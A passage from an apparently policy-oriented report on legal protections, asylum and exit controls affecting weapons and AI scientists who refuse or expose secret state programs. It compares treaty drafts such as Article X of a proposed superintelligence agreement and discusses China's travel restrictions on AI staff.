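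He also wanted scientists' organizations to keep registers of who works where, and to notice when someone changes jobs or stops publishing. A register would help colleagues abroad notice the disappearance of a scientist imprisoned for turning down military work, but it could also draw a security service's attention to someone who had left quietly.

### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

An international group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts turned these ideas into treaty language. Costa Rica submitted their Model Nuclear Weapons Convention to the UN in 1997. Ten years later Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted an update, which is annexed to the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives* (2008). Its main provisions on insiders are in Article VII:

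1. People must report violations to a new international agency, and this duty overrides secrecy laws and employment contracts.
2. No country may arrest, prosecute or try someone for giving the agency or a national authority information about a known or suspected violation.
3. Employers may not discriminate against anyone who has reported a suspected violation, helped an investigation or "opposed any practice as a suspected violation".
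4. Someone who suffers an adverse official decision at home because of a report can appeal to the agency, whose ruling is final.
5. Someone who reports a violation and is in danger where they live has a right of asylum in every other member country.

The drafters put square brackets around disputed wording, including a requirement that informants act in good faith, a promise to keep reports confidential and a power to pay rewards.

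These provisions would greatly help a scientist who goes to the agency. The second would abolish the offense that most exposes them to prison, but it would not have covered Vanunu, because he took his photographs to a newspaper. The rules against prosecution and dismissal protect people who report a "suspected" violation, but the right of asylum is for those who report "a violation". A government could therefore argue that a scientist who was honestly mistaken had no right to stay.

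The third provision is unusual because it could help someone who only refuses. An engineer who tells her manager that she won't work on a warhead because she thinks it is illegal has "opposed" the practice, even if she tells nobody else. The clause protects her job but doesn't give her asylum. She would have trouble using it if she resigned without giving a reason.

If she knew about the warhead and kept quiet, she would also be breaking the treaty's first rule, which required her to report it. The model convention does not list silence among its crimes, but Bohn's version would have made it one. Rotblat's conduct in 1944 would have breached the duty he later proposed.

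The convention would give some help to people who have already worked on a banned program. It makes nuclear weapons research a crime for individuals, so many of the best-informed witnesses would be offenders. Anyone who admitted a violation before the agency heard of it from another source could escape punishment, depending on how serious the violation was and whether its effects were reversible. Governments closing weapons facilities would also have to plan new jobs for the staff. Scientists could then leave weapons work without informing on anyone, much as the Moscow science center allowed them to do.

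### Michael Levi's scheme

Societal verification was at a political disadvantage because its supporters usually wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and the countries that had them did not. In *Weapons Scientists as Whistle Blowers* (winter 2003–04), Levi proposed using it on countries suspected of secret weapons programs instead. He developed the proposal further in the 2004 Brookings article on Vanunu's release.

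He would begin with a permanent American program, open to weapons scientists from any country, unlike the 2003 Senate bill for Iraqis. The United States would offer permanent residence to those who exposed an illegal program, and to their families. It would then press its allies to pass similar laws. If it acted alone, it might find the number of defectors too costly, and international inspectors might dismiss them as products of American intelligence.

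The next proposed step was for the UN Security Council to pass two resolutions. The first would establish that scientists who reveal illegal weapons programs can claim refugee status, and would settle how they could defect, what they had to prove and who was responsible for helping them. It would not protect anyone automatically. The second would name a country of concern and give scientists from that country automatic protection.

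Finally, Levi wanted to write the scheme into the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Members would have to:

- let inspectors interview any of their scientists freely, with a refusal counting as a violation just like barring inspectors from a building;
- admit a quota of scientists who expose programs, along with their families;
- reject the reading of the Refugee Convention that excludes scientists because they worked on an illegal program.

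Levi also suggested requiring member states to pass laws that let scientists emigrate freely. This part of the scheme would do the most for scientists who quietly refuse, because they could leave without explaining why or handing over any secrets. Levi admitted that authoritarian governments might ignore such laws. But a travel ban on a scientist would then be a treaty breach rather than an internal matter, so other countries could object to it.

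Scientists in closed countries can't use a program they have never heard of. Levi wanted nuclear inspectors from the IAEA to explain the program during routine visits in every country, so that no government felt singled out. The body that enforces the chemical weapons ban could do the same. Biological weapons scientists were harder to reach because the treaty banning those weapons has no inspections. Scientific societies could help through journals and conferences, which reach people in nearly every country. As in Iraq, though, inspectors who promoted asylum could lose the host government's cooperation.

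Levi argued in the first article that the arrangements would barely intrude on American sovereignty, but conceded in the second that they would erode it in ways many Americans would dislike. The later version was more demanding because its rules on interviews and quotas would have applied to the United States as well as to Syria and North Korea.

### Who has to prove the claim

Levi noted that any program of this kind has to decide whom to believe. He imagined a defector who points to a building on a map and says that anthrax for weapons is made there. By the time inspectors arrive, the government may have scrubbed the building clean.

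If defectors have to prove their claims, honest people will stay silent. If inspectors have a 40 percent chance of arriving before the evidence disappears, for example, a scientist who tells the truth has a 60 percent chance of being left without protection after betraying the government. If the host country has to disprove the claims instead, liars will apply. A liar would have an 80 percent chance of getting permanent residence if investigators could disprove only one invented story in five.

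Levi proposed using both rules. Scientists from most countries would have to prove their claims, but the president could designate certain countries as urgent concerns, and the United States would presume that scientists from those countries were telling the truth. Anyone shown to have lied would lose protection and face deportation, with further penalties depending on whether they lied out of self-interest or malice. The standard for proving a lie would be very high so that honest people weren't afraid to come forward.

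The system works well for some known cases. Vanunu came from a country that Washington would not have designated, but he had photographs and could have met the burden of proof. A North Korean engineer who escaped with no documents would benefit from the presumption. Curveball would have benefited too, since Iraq would surely have been on the list. The failure to find the mobile laboratories he described didn't prove that they never existed, so he might have kept his residence for years.

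An honest scientist from an undesignated country who has no documents fares badly under the system. That could include someone exposing a program run by an American ally, or by a country nobody yet suspects, where an insider's warning would be most valuable.

Designation at the Security Council would be even more selective. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council could never name any of them as a country of concern. This rules out the two countries with the most advanced AI programs, the United States and China. Scientists from either would have to rely on the first resolution and prove their claims.

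The threat of deportation is also weaker than it looks. Someone who has publicly accused a dictatorship of making anthrax may face torture there even if the accusation was false, and the Convention against Torture would then forbid sending them back. The host country could still fine or imprison someone who lied, or replace their permanent residence with a lesser status.

A better arrangement would keep the decision about refuge separate from the decision about the weapons. Officials deciding whether to grant residence could presume that a scientist from a designated country is honest, while intelligence analysts would assess the scientist's claims without presuming anything either way. If the scientist was lying, the only harm from the officials' presumption would then be one undeserved visa.

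Claims about secret AI programs would be especially hard to prove. Levi thought the defector could reasonably bear the burden of proof when the claim concerned a large, fixed plant with no innocent use, such as an undeclared plutonium factory. Few AI facilities fit that description, and their operators can delete a model much faster than they could dismantle a centrifuge plant. Almost every claim about a secret AI program would therefore resemble Levi's anthrax example.

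### Article X of the superintelligence treaty

The most detailed protection for AI insiders appears in a draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone built artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks, with current methods, it would lead to human extinction. The treaty would stop countries from developing superintelligence. Article X covers intelligence, informants and surprise inspections.

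The article covers people who, in good faith, give the treaty's agency or a member government credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about other activities that seriously risk human extinction. They can be employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers or anyone else with relevant information. It also covers family members and close associates who helped or are at risk. Requiring credible information is a sensible compromise, since it demands more than an accusation but less than confirmation by inspection. The article doesn't say who decides what is credible.

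The banned reprisals include dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, lawsuits, prosecution, threats, violence, imprisonment, cancelled visas and restrictions on movement. The ban on movement restrictions would cover travel bans like the one that has kept Vanunu in Israel. Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements would be void where they prevented a protected report. A country that mistreated an informant would be violating the treaty.

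Informants could report through secure, confidential channels, anonymously if they wished. Each member would set up its own channel, connected to the agency's. Revealing an informant's identity without authorization would violate the treaty. A national channel might work well in a country with independent courts, but using one would be risky for an insider in a police state.

Members would also have to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to informants and their families, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. None of the earlier proposals dealt so directly with the journey. A travel document helps someone whose passport has been revoked, as Edward Snowden's was, but it doesn't get informants past their own country's border guards unless the government they have just accused honors it.

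In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley research group that Yudkowsky founded, published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It keeps the protections for informants almost word for word, including asylum, documents and transit. The paper explains that neither the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's inspection system protects informants from their own governments, and that the Refugee Convention might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover people who expose AI programs. It also considers rewards, but notes that these may look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

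Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title in July. Its abstract describes the same framework, based on chip tracking and research restrictions. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists protections and confidential channels for whistleblowers but leaves out asylum.

Other changes in the 2025 version would make informants less safe. In the book's treaty, a majority of the agency's executive council could approve a surprise inspection. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree to an inspection. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret training run, China could veto the visit to the site. The council also decides whether a country has violated the agreement. Unless the accused country had to abstain, it could block a finding that it had punished an informant.

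Reports might not stay confidential either. One paragraph of Article X requires the agreement's technical body to protect informants' identities. Another requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If the second rule applies to informants' reports, the body would have to pass an engineer's warning about the Chinese government to that government. Removing the engineer's name might not be enough, because perhaps only a dozen people knew what was in the report. Exempting informants' reports from the sharing rule could fix this.

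The interview rules give researchers less protection than Levi's do. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, and the researcher's home country could oversee the conversation "to ensure no misconduct". Iraqi scientists were reluctant to talk even when their government had formally agreed not to be present, so an AI researcher being watched by a government official would have strong reason to say nothing.

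### How much AI verification would rely on insiders

Several other recent studies of how to verify AI agreements also rely on insiders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends asylum guarantees for people who report violations and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It rates such programs as highly feasible and achievable in less than a year. A willing government could probably pass an asylum law that quickly. Building a channel safe enough for staff at a Chinese or American laboratory to trust with their lives would be much harder in that time, and convincing them that it was safe would be harder still.

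*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats staff as one of six layers of checking. It distinguishes whistleblowers, who reveal violations on purpose, from interviewees, who may reveal them by accident. Interviewees could agree on a false story beforehand, though they might struggle to tell it convincingly. Inspectors could protect legitimate secrets by asking only a narrow set of questions that both sides had approved.

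Interviewing everyone would also protect those who want to talk. If inspectors meet all 200 engineers in private for the same length of time, the security service doesn't know whom to blame for a leak, whereas it would if they met only one. As a legal precedent, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already gives inspectors a right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. The paper also suggests interviewing people close to the researchers, which could put relatives under suspicion even though they never chose to be involved.

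The number of people needing refuge would probably be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. If 1 percent of them exposed a violation and each brought three relatives, 200 people would need somewhere to live, and twenty countries could take ten each. The risk of attracting too many people, which worried Levi, is smaller for AI than it was for Iraq, where thousands worked on weapons.

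### What the drafts leave out

The three main proposals differ most in what happens after a scientist asks for help.

| | Model Nuclear Weapons Convention | Levi's scheme | Article X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets refuge | Anyone in danger for reporting a violation to the agency | Weapons scientists who expose an illegal program, and their families | Anyone who gives credible information in good faith, and their families |
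| Which country admits them | Any other member | Each member, up to a quota | Not specified |
| Help with leaving | None specified | A right to emigrate | Travel documents and safe transit |
| Refusal without a report | Job protection for those who voice an objection | The right to emigrate | None |

None of the proposals has a rule for deciding which country must take a particular scientist. When every member owes the same scientist asylum, each can wait for another to offer it. Levi's quotas set how many people a country must take but not which ones, so governments would compete for the chief designer and leave the technician until last. A treaty could solve this fairly simply by assigning responsibility to the country where the scientist first asks for help, and by naming a default country for scientists who are still at home.

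The drafts would also do little to constrain governments that don't join. Article X would still help some insiders in those countries, because it protects people who report extinction risks as well as treaty violations. A member would have to offer asylum to an engineer who escaped from a non-member's secret laboratory. But the non-member would not have promised to let the engineer leave or to refrain from punishing the engineer's family. Members can also withdraw. MIRI's version requires 12 months' notice, so an informant who had stayed at home because of the ban on retaliation would have a year to leave the country.

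Many state AI programs would fall outside Article X even in member countries. The agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits training a model with more than 10^24 operations and restricts research that brings superintelligence closer, but permits AI for specific applications. A government could use an existing model to choose bombing targets, or train a small one to pick out members of a religious minority, without breaking these rules. An engineer who reported either use would probably not be reporting a violation or a risk of extinction, and so would get no protection.

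Article X would protect the same engineer even less if they refused the work and said nothing, because it covers only people who provide information. The drafters could fill this gap by extending the ban on retaliation to anyone who declines work they reasonably believe the treaty forbids. Asylum for such people would be harder to agree on, since the agency would have no report to check, but a right to emigrate like Levi's would avoid that problem.

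### How far governments have gone

In these two submissions, only Costa Rica and Malaysia formally put the model convention before the UN, and they presented it as a work in progress rather than a text to sign. A UN working group discussed it in Geneva in 2013, according to *Protecting Whistleblowers* (Avery, 2013). A later working group listed citizen reporting among possible ways to verify nuclear disarmament.

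The best opportunity came in 2017, when about 130 countries negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, urged them to include a "Rotblat clause" that would require citizens to report banned activities and protect those who did. The negotiators did not agree to it, even though no nuclear-armed country took part in the talks and the governments involved had no arsenals to hide.

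No government has adopted Levi's full scheme, and the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons still give informants no right to asylum. Article X has no government sponsor either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and MIRI proposes reaching it in stages. The United States and China would start with joint promises about cyberattacks and tracking of their own chips, then set up secure communication between officials, and later negotiate binding limits. Insiders would get no protection until the last stage, although asylum is one of the few parts of the plan that a country could introduce alone.

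## Why states block, ration or misuse this protection

No government has promised to let AI insiders leave, and China has been making it harder. The United States and European countries want foreign AI researchers for their own laboratories, but they suspect some of these researchers of spying and are closing routes to asylum.

### China's exit rules

China's new travel regulation took effect on September 15, 2026. The text, which the country's cabinet, the State Council (2026), issued in July, lets officials stop Chinese citizens from leaving on three new grounds:

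| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security or interests | A national ministry or the person's provincial government | Six months to three years after the person returns |
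| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national ministry | No limit stated |

The technology rule matters most for AI researchers. A ban under it can last indefinitely, and officials need only show that harm might occur.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that someone's occupation or employer is not enough to justify a travel ban. In theory, an engineer who only refuses to work on a military model can still travel. But they advise companies to check whether remote access or even a conversation could count as exporting controlled technology, and to look closely at employees who plan to join a foreign competitor. An engineer who resigned on principle and then accepted a job in London could therefore come under suspicion because of the job. An engineer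 who described a secret system to a foreign journalist would be in much more danger, since the description could itself be the violation.

Officials normally have to give a banned person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They can withhold both if disclosure might affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that would probably cover most cases involving a state AI program.

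The regulation's stated aims include protecting travelers' rights and safeguarding "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". China's internet regulator has said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The government also wants to stop gangs from luring citizens abroad to work in online scams.

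Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the security grounds "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). He added that outsiders will learn how China uses the rules only when it applies them. Timewell (2026), a Japanese business blog, had found no reported use of the technology ban as of November 6.

China already used exit bans widely. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group in Spain, counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025, after a tenfold increase in five years (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). Many of these verdicts presumably come from debt cases and other ordinary lawsuits. People often discover they are banned only when they try to travel.

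### Travel limits on AI staff and their families

China reportedly also limits travel by AI staff who have broken no rule. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that the authorities had told leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including founders, researchers and executives, that they needed official approval before going abroad. Officials choose people partly by their importance to the country, not just by their rank or employer. China has long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies in this way, but extending the practice to private firms was unusual.

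On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. The new limits are not a total ban, and it is unclear whether they apply to the family of every restricted person. Bloomberg's sources said the government plans to add more people over time.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the first report. Both are still plausible because China has treated other groups of scientists this way for years.

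Travel limits like these make most forms of refuge useless, because a scientist can't use refugee status, a rescue fellowship or a work visa without first crossing the border. The Soviet biologist Vladimir Pasechnik could defect because he was on a trip to France. A Chinese AI researcher on the list would need government permission for such a trip, and might have to leave a spouse and child behind. Since officials select people for their importance, the researchers whose refusal would slow a program most are also the least likely to get out.

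Bloomberg suggests the policy may push ambitious engineers abroad earlier in their careers. Someone who leaves as a graduate student avoids the list, but has no state AI program to expose and may have none to refuse.

Other governments use similar controls. At least 55 restrict movement to punish or intimidate their critics, according to *Authoritarians Tighten Controls on Freedom of Movement*, a 2024 press release from Freedom House, an American group that monitors political freedom.

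### The security case for exit controls

Governments have serious reasons to restrict some scientists. Border guards can't confiscate what an engineer remembers. If that includes the weaknesses of an air-defense system, an enemy could use the information to kill people who had nothing to do with the program. Officials also can't reliably distinguish a conscientious engineer from one working for a foreign company or spy service. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

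A few researchers can also make a large difference to a country's AI progress. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, cites research on DeepSeek, whose progress depended on about 200 researchers, roughly a quarter of whom had spent time at American institutions. He suggests that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by keeping those 50 or so people from going home, though he doesn't endorse the tactic. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to justify barring them from leaving China again.

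Chinese authorities also worried that the United States might detain AI executives as diplomatic leverage, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. That worry has some basis. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive at the Chinese company Huawei, on American fraud charges. President Donald Trump then said he might intervene in her case if it would help him get a trade deal.

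Foreign governments may even kill scientists. Frazier reports that more than 100 nuclear scientists have faced capture, threats, injury or death since 1944. But keeping scientists at home doesn't necessarily make them safer. Israel killed at least nine Iranian nuclear scientists in Iran in June 2025.

These dangers can justify temporary limits on people who know particular secrets, but they are a much weaker justification for open-ended limits or for restricting a researcher's child. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, with exceptions for national security. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, said that holding state secrets is not by itself enough reason to stop someone from leaving. Israel and Iran have joined the treaty. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

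A government can cite secrecy for years to stop people from leaving. The Soviet Union refused exit visas to thousands of Jewish citizens, often because they or a relative had once done secret work. Alexander Lerner, a leading researcher in cybernetics, applied to leave in 1971 and got out in 1988. Anything secret he knew in 1971 was probably obsolete long before he left. AI methods become outdated even faster, so limiting such travel bans to one or two years would probably protect most technical secrets.

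### Pressure on people who have left

A scientist who flees abroad may still be in danger. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, a Freedom House report, count 126 cases in 2025 in which governments used direct, physical means to silence critics abroad. They have recorded 1,375 cases since 2014, by at least 54 governments, and consider China the worst offender.

In 2025, 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations made up 77 percent of these cases, so the immediate threat is often the host country's own police or immigration officers. In February 2025, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China, even though other countries had offered to take them. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said the deportations helped avoid "retaliation from China".

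Scientists would probably be safer from such attacks in Europe or North America. Only 14 of the 2025 cases happened in Europe and 10 in the Americas. But the database leaves out online threats and pressure on relatives at home, which are probably much more common.

If a scientist exposes a program, the home state can also bring criminal charges and pursue the scientist through Interpol, which helps police in its 196 member countries share information. Interpol has 45 people to review an average of more than 10,000 wanted-person notices a year, or over 220 each. Governments used Interpol notices in at least 11 of the 2025 cases. A scientist who refused quietly is harder to pursue this way unless the government invents a charge.

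Shahram Amiri's case suggests that a government can reach an exile without sending anyone after them. Amiri was a researcher at Malek Ashtar University of Technology, one of the institutions that Omid Kokabee says tried to recruit him. Amiri disappeared in 2009 while on a pilgrimage in Saudi Arabia and later turned up in the United States. American officials said the CIA had paid him $5 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, according to NPR's *Iran Executes Scientist, Bringing Deadly End To A 'Wilderness Of Mirrors'* (2016). Amiri said the CIA had drugged and abducted him.

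He flew home in July 2010 without the money, and officials welcomed him as a hero. Iran later arrested him and sentenced him to ten years in prison, according to Iran Human Rights' *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist (UPDATE)*. Iran executed him on August 3, 2016.

Nobody has established why Amiri returned to Iran. HaghighatNejad (2016), in *Shahram Amiri Is Executed, Taking His Secrets to the Grave*, writes that Iran may have threatened his family. Physics Today's *Iranian nuclear scientist executed* (2016) treats the question as open. Homesickness, a change of heart and a real abduction are also possible. If the threats were real, the American offer failed because it protected Amiri but left his son in Iran. China's reported limits on spouses and children could put other scientists in the same position.

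### Welcoming rivals' insiders and prosecuting one's own

Governments that shelter a rival's insiders are often harsh toward their own. Britain took in Pasechnik in 1989. In 2003 it charged Katharine Gun, a translator at its intelligence agency GCHQ, under the Official Secrets Act for leaking an American request for help spying on UN Security Council members before the Iraq war. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year. Russia gave Edward Snowden citizenship, but in 2024 its courts sentenced two hypersonics specialists, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, to 14 and 15 years for treason. Colleagues said the scientists had shared nothing secret.

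Part of this difference is defensible. An insider in a democracy can often complain to an inspector general or a legislator, and a government may reasonably expect people to try that first. An Iranian physicist usually can't do this. That is a reason to treat democracies differently from dictatorships, but it doesn't justify helping an insider from a hostile dictatorship while turning away one from a friendly dictatorship.

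### What host countries gain

Refugee scientists can greatly benefit the country that takes them in. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by the economists Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, compares US patents in the fields of chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States with US patents in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

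Émigrés might have chosen fields that were already about to grow in the United States. To check this, the economists also used the fields of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed, wherever they ended up, and again found a substantial increase. Most of the gain came from new researchers entering the émigrés' fields, not from existing inventors becoming more productive.

The study is strong evidence that sheltering scientists can pay for itself. But the economists could measure the benefit only because the chemists' work led to patents. A government that admits people for such benefits will favor those with the most useful skills, regardless of who is in the most danger. American universities did much the same in the 1930s.

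### Fear of spies

The case of Klaus Fuchs is probably the best argument for screening refugee scientists. Fuchs, a German communist, fled the Nazis and reached Britain in 1933. During the Second World War he worked on the atomic bomb in Britain and the United States and gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. He acted out of political conviction, so an official who tested only his sincerity might well have admitted him.

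Screening can also have unintended effects. Britain kept Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, out of its secret radar research because of their origins, which left them free to think about uranium. In 1940 they worked out that an atomic bomb was feasible, and their memorandum led to the British bomb project.

Modern screening often looks at where someone has worked. In 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy, which directs civilian technology to the armed forces. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University estimated that this could affect 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Because past employment can be enough to exclude someone, an engineer who left a military laboratory for reasons of conscience could be turned away just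 like one who still works there, unless officials made an exception in the national interest.

American export rules are another obstacle because they treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as exporting it to that person's country, so the employer may need a license. The rules exempt permanent residents and people with asylum, who can therefore take jobs that may be closed to a scientist on a temporary visa. This is another reason for host countries to decide asylum claims quickly.

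### Fewer places for refugees

Wealthy countries are also tightening asylum for everyone. The Trump administration capped the number of refugees the United States admits from abroad at 7,500 for the year ending in September 2026, down from 125,000 two years earlier. People already in the United States apply for asylum instead, and in December 2025 the immigration service paused decisions on the asylum claims it handles. Immigration judges kept ruling on other claims, including Guan Heng's, but approved few. A June 2025 proclamation had also barred most Iranians from entering the country.

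The United States has sent some people back to the governments they fled. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan report that in 2025 it deported a Russian dissident and a Russian army deserter, and that Russia promptly arrested both. The United States also flew dozens of asylum seekers to Iran. An Iranian American legal group says American officials first let Iranian consular staff visit the detainees to persuade them to go home. For a scientist hiding from a security service, such a visit could be as dangerous as deportation.

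Since June 2026, European Union rules have required a fast border procedure for some asylum applicants, including people from countries whose citizens usually lose their claims and people officials consider a security danger. A separate change makes it easier to reject a claim without examining it if another country could protect the applicant. A scientist who arrives with a valid visa can usually avoid the border procedure, but China's travel limits make such trips harder to arrange.

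In November 2025 the British government announced that it would make refugee status temporary, with a review every two and a half years. Many refugees would have to wait 20 years to settle permanently. The reviews would be especially risky for someone who exposed a secret program, because their home government can drop a charge long enough to make return look safe and then bring it again.

These cuts to asylum are mostly responses to the number of arrivals and to voters' opposition, and have little to do with scientists. Governments can still make exceptions for people they want. As ordinary asylum shrinks, a scientist's chance of refuge depends more on these exceptions, and so on being useful to the government that grants them.

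### Operation Paperclip

The United States has previously recruited weapons scientists with little regard for their consciences. Operation Paperclip, which began in 1945, brought about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to the country. President Harry Truman ordered officials to exclude active supporters of Nazism, but the officers who ran the program played down Nazi ties in the records of people they wanted.

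Wernher von Braun was an SS officer. Prisoners from the Dora concentration camp built his V-2 rockets in conditions that killed thousands of them. Arthur Rudolph managed production at the V-2 factory. Both men later helped develop the rocket that took Americans to the Moon. In 1984 Rudolph left the United States and gave up his citizenship rather than fight a case over his wartime conduct.

American officials also wanted to keep these men from the Soviet Union, which wanted them too. In October 1946 Soviet forces moved more than 2,000 German specialists east, many against their will. Both countries competed for rocket engineers because they feared falling behind. But the competition rewarded people for having built weapons, since an engineer who had stayed out of the German rocket program had less to offer either side.

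If a government selected AI scientists this way, others would learn that staying longer in a program made them more attractive to it.

### How refuge can strengthen a rival's program

Even a host that chose only conscientious scientists could end up encouraging an arms race. Suppose an engineer contributes 10 units of strength to her country's military AI program. When she leaves in refusal, a replacement restores 6 units, so the program loses 4. If a military laboratory in the host country then hires her and she contributes 8 there, the two programs together are 4 units stronger than before she refused.

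If the scientist does civilian work after leaving, instead of joining the foreign military laboratory, the two programs together are 4 units weaker. Her own government's program loses 4 units relative to the foreign one, compared with 12 if she joins the laboratory. A government worried mainly about falling behind would therefore have three times as much reason to stop her from leaving if it expected her to join the laboratory.

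East Germany shows how far a government may go to keep its skilled people. About three million people left for the West between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and well trained, and West Germany treated them as citizens. In August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall to stop people from leaving.

ChinaTechNews attributes China's travel limits on senior engineers to fears that Western companies were poaching them. There is no evidence that offers of refuge to conscientious AI researchers caused the limits, and very few such offers exist. But security officials have little reason to care whether an engineer leaves for reasons of conscience or for money if the result is the same. A large refuge program would therefore probably provoke tighter controls, especially if the people it helped joined American defense contractors.

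### Possible remedies

A host could offer a special visa to scientists who agree to do no military work for, say, five years. Most people who left a military program for moral reasons would give up little by accepting. The condition would need a clear test, because a company like Google sells similar AI to civilian and military customers. The test could rule out jobs at defense ministries and on projects they fund. Such a condition would fit a special visa better than refugee status, since the Refugee Convention gives recognized refugees a right to work. The host would still get civilian benefits like those the German chemists brought.

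The condition would be less convincing for scientists who had exposed a program. If they had given its secrets to the host's intelligence service, the host would already have gained a military advantage, whatever job they took next. Reporting to an international body would reduce this problem if the body didn't pass the military details on to its members.

Neutral host countries might look less threatening to the home state, but few have strong AI research and are willing to resist pressure. Finland and Sweden have joined NATO. Switzerland has excellent universities, but American AI companies have offices in Zurich, so moving there doesn't guarantee civilian work. A small neutral country may also be easier to intimidate. Thailand deported the 40 Uyghurs even though it had no military quarrel with China.

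An international body could match scientists with hosts and keep any one country from collecting all the best engineers. The UN refugee agency already proposes refugees for resettlement, though governments decide whom to accept. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a possible model for employing the scientists directly. Its founding treaty requires it to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results. Publication would stop the host from keeping discoveries to itself, but it could also spread dangerous AI methods. Politics also affects CERN, which ended its cooperation agreements with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

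A refuge program would gain the most credibility by protecting insiders from allied states as well as from rivals. If a country protected only its rivals' insiders, a conscientious engineer would look like a foreign recruit. The country could more plausibly claim to be acting on principle if it also protected a British or Israeli engineer who had exposed grave abuses. States are least likely to adopt this remedy, because allies share intelligence and would retaliate. Refusing to extradite the engineer would be easier than granting asylum, since courts can refuse under existing exceptions for political offenses and the government wouldn't have to condemn an ally publicly.

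Scientists who can't leave need outside pressure on their own government. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants large sums for their schooling. It largely stopped in 1973 after protests in the US Congress. Congress then passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975, then rose to 51,000 in 1979. The threat of trade penalties may have helped end the education charge, but the law did not bring a steady increase in departures.

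An exchange might work better for AI. China could agree to lift travel limits on researchers two years after they leave sensitive work, and to exempt their families entirely. In return, the United States could agree not to employ these researchers on military projects. Each government would give up something it values, and either could break the deal fairly easily. But the deal would address China's fear of strengthening an American military program, whereas offering more visas would increase that fear.
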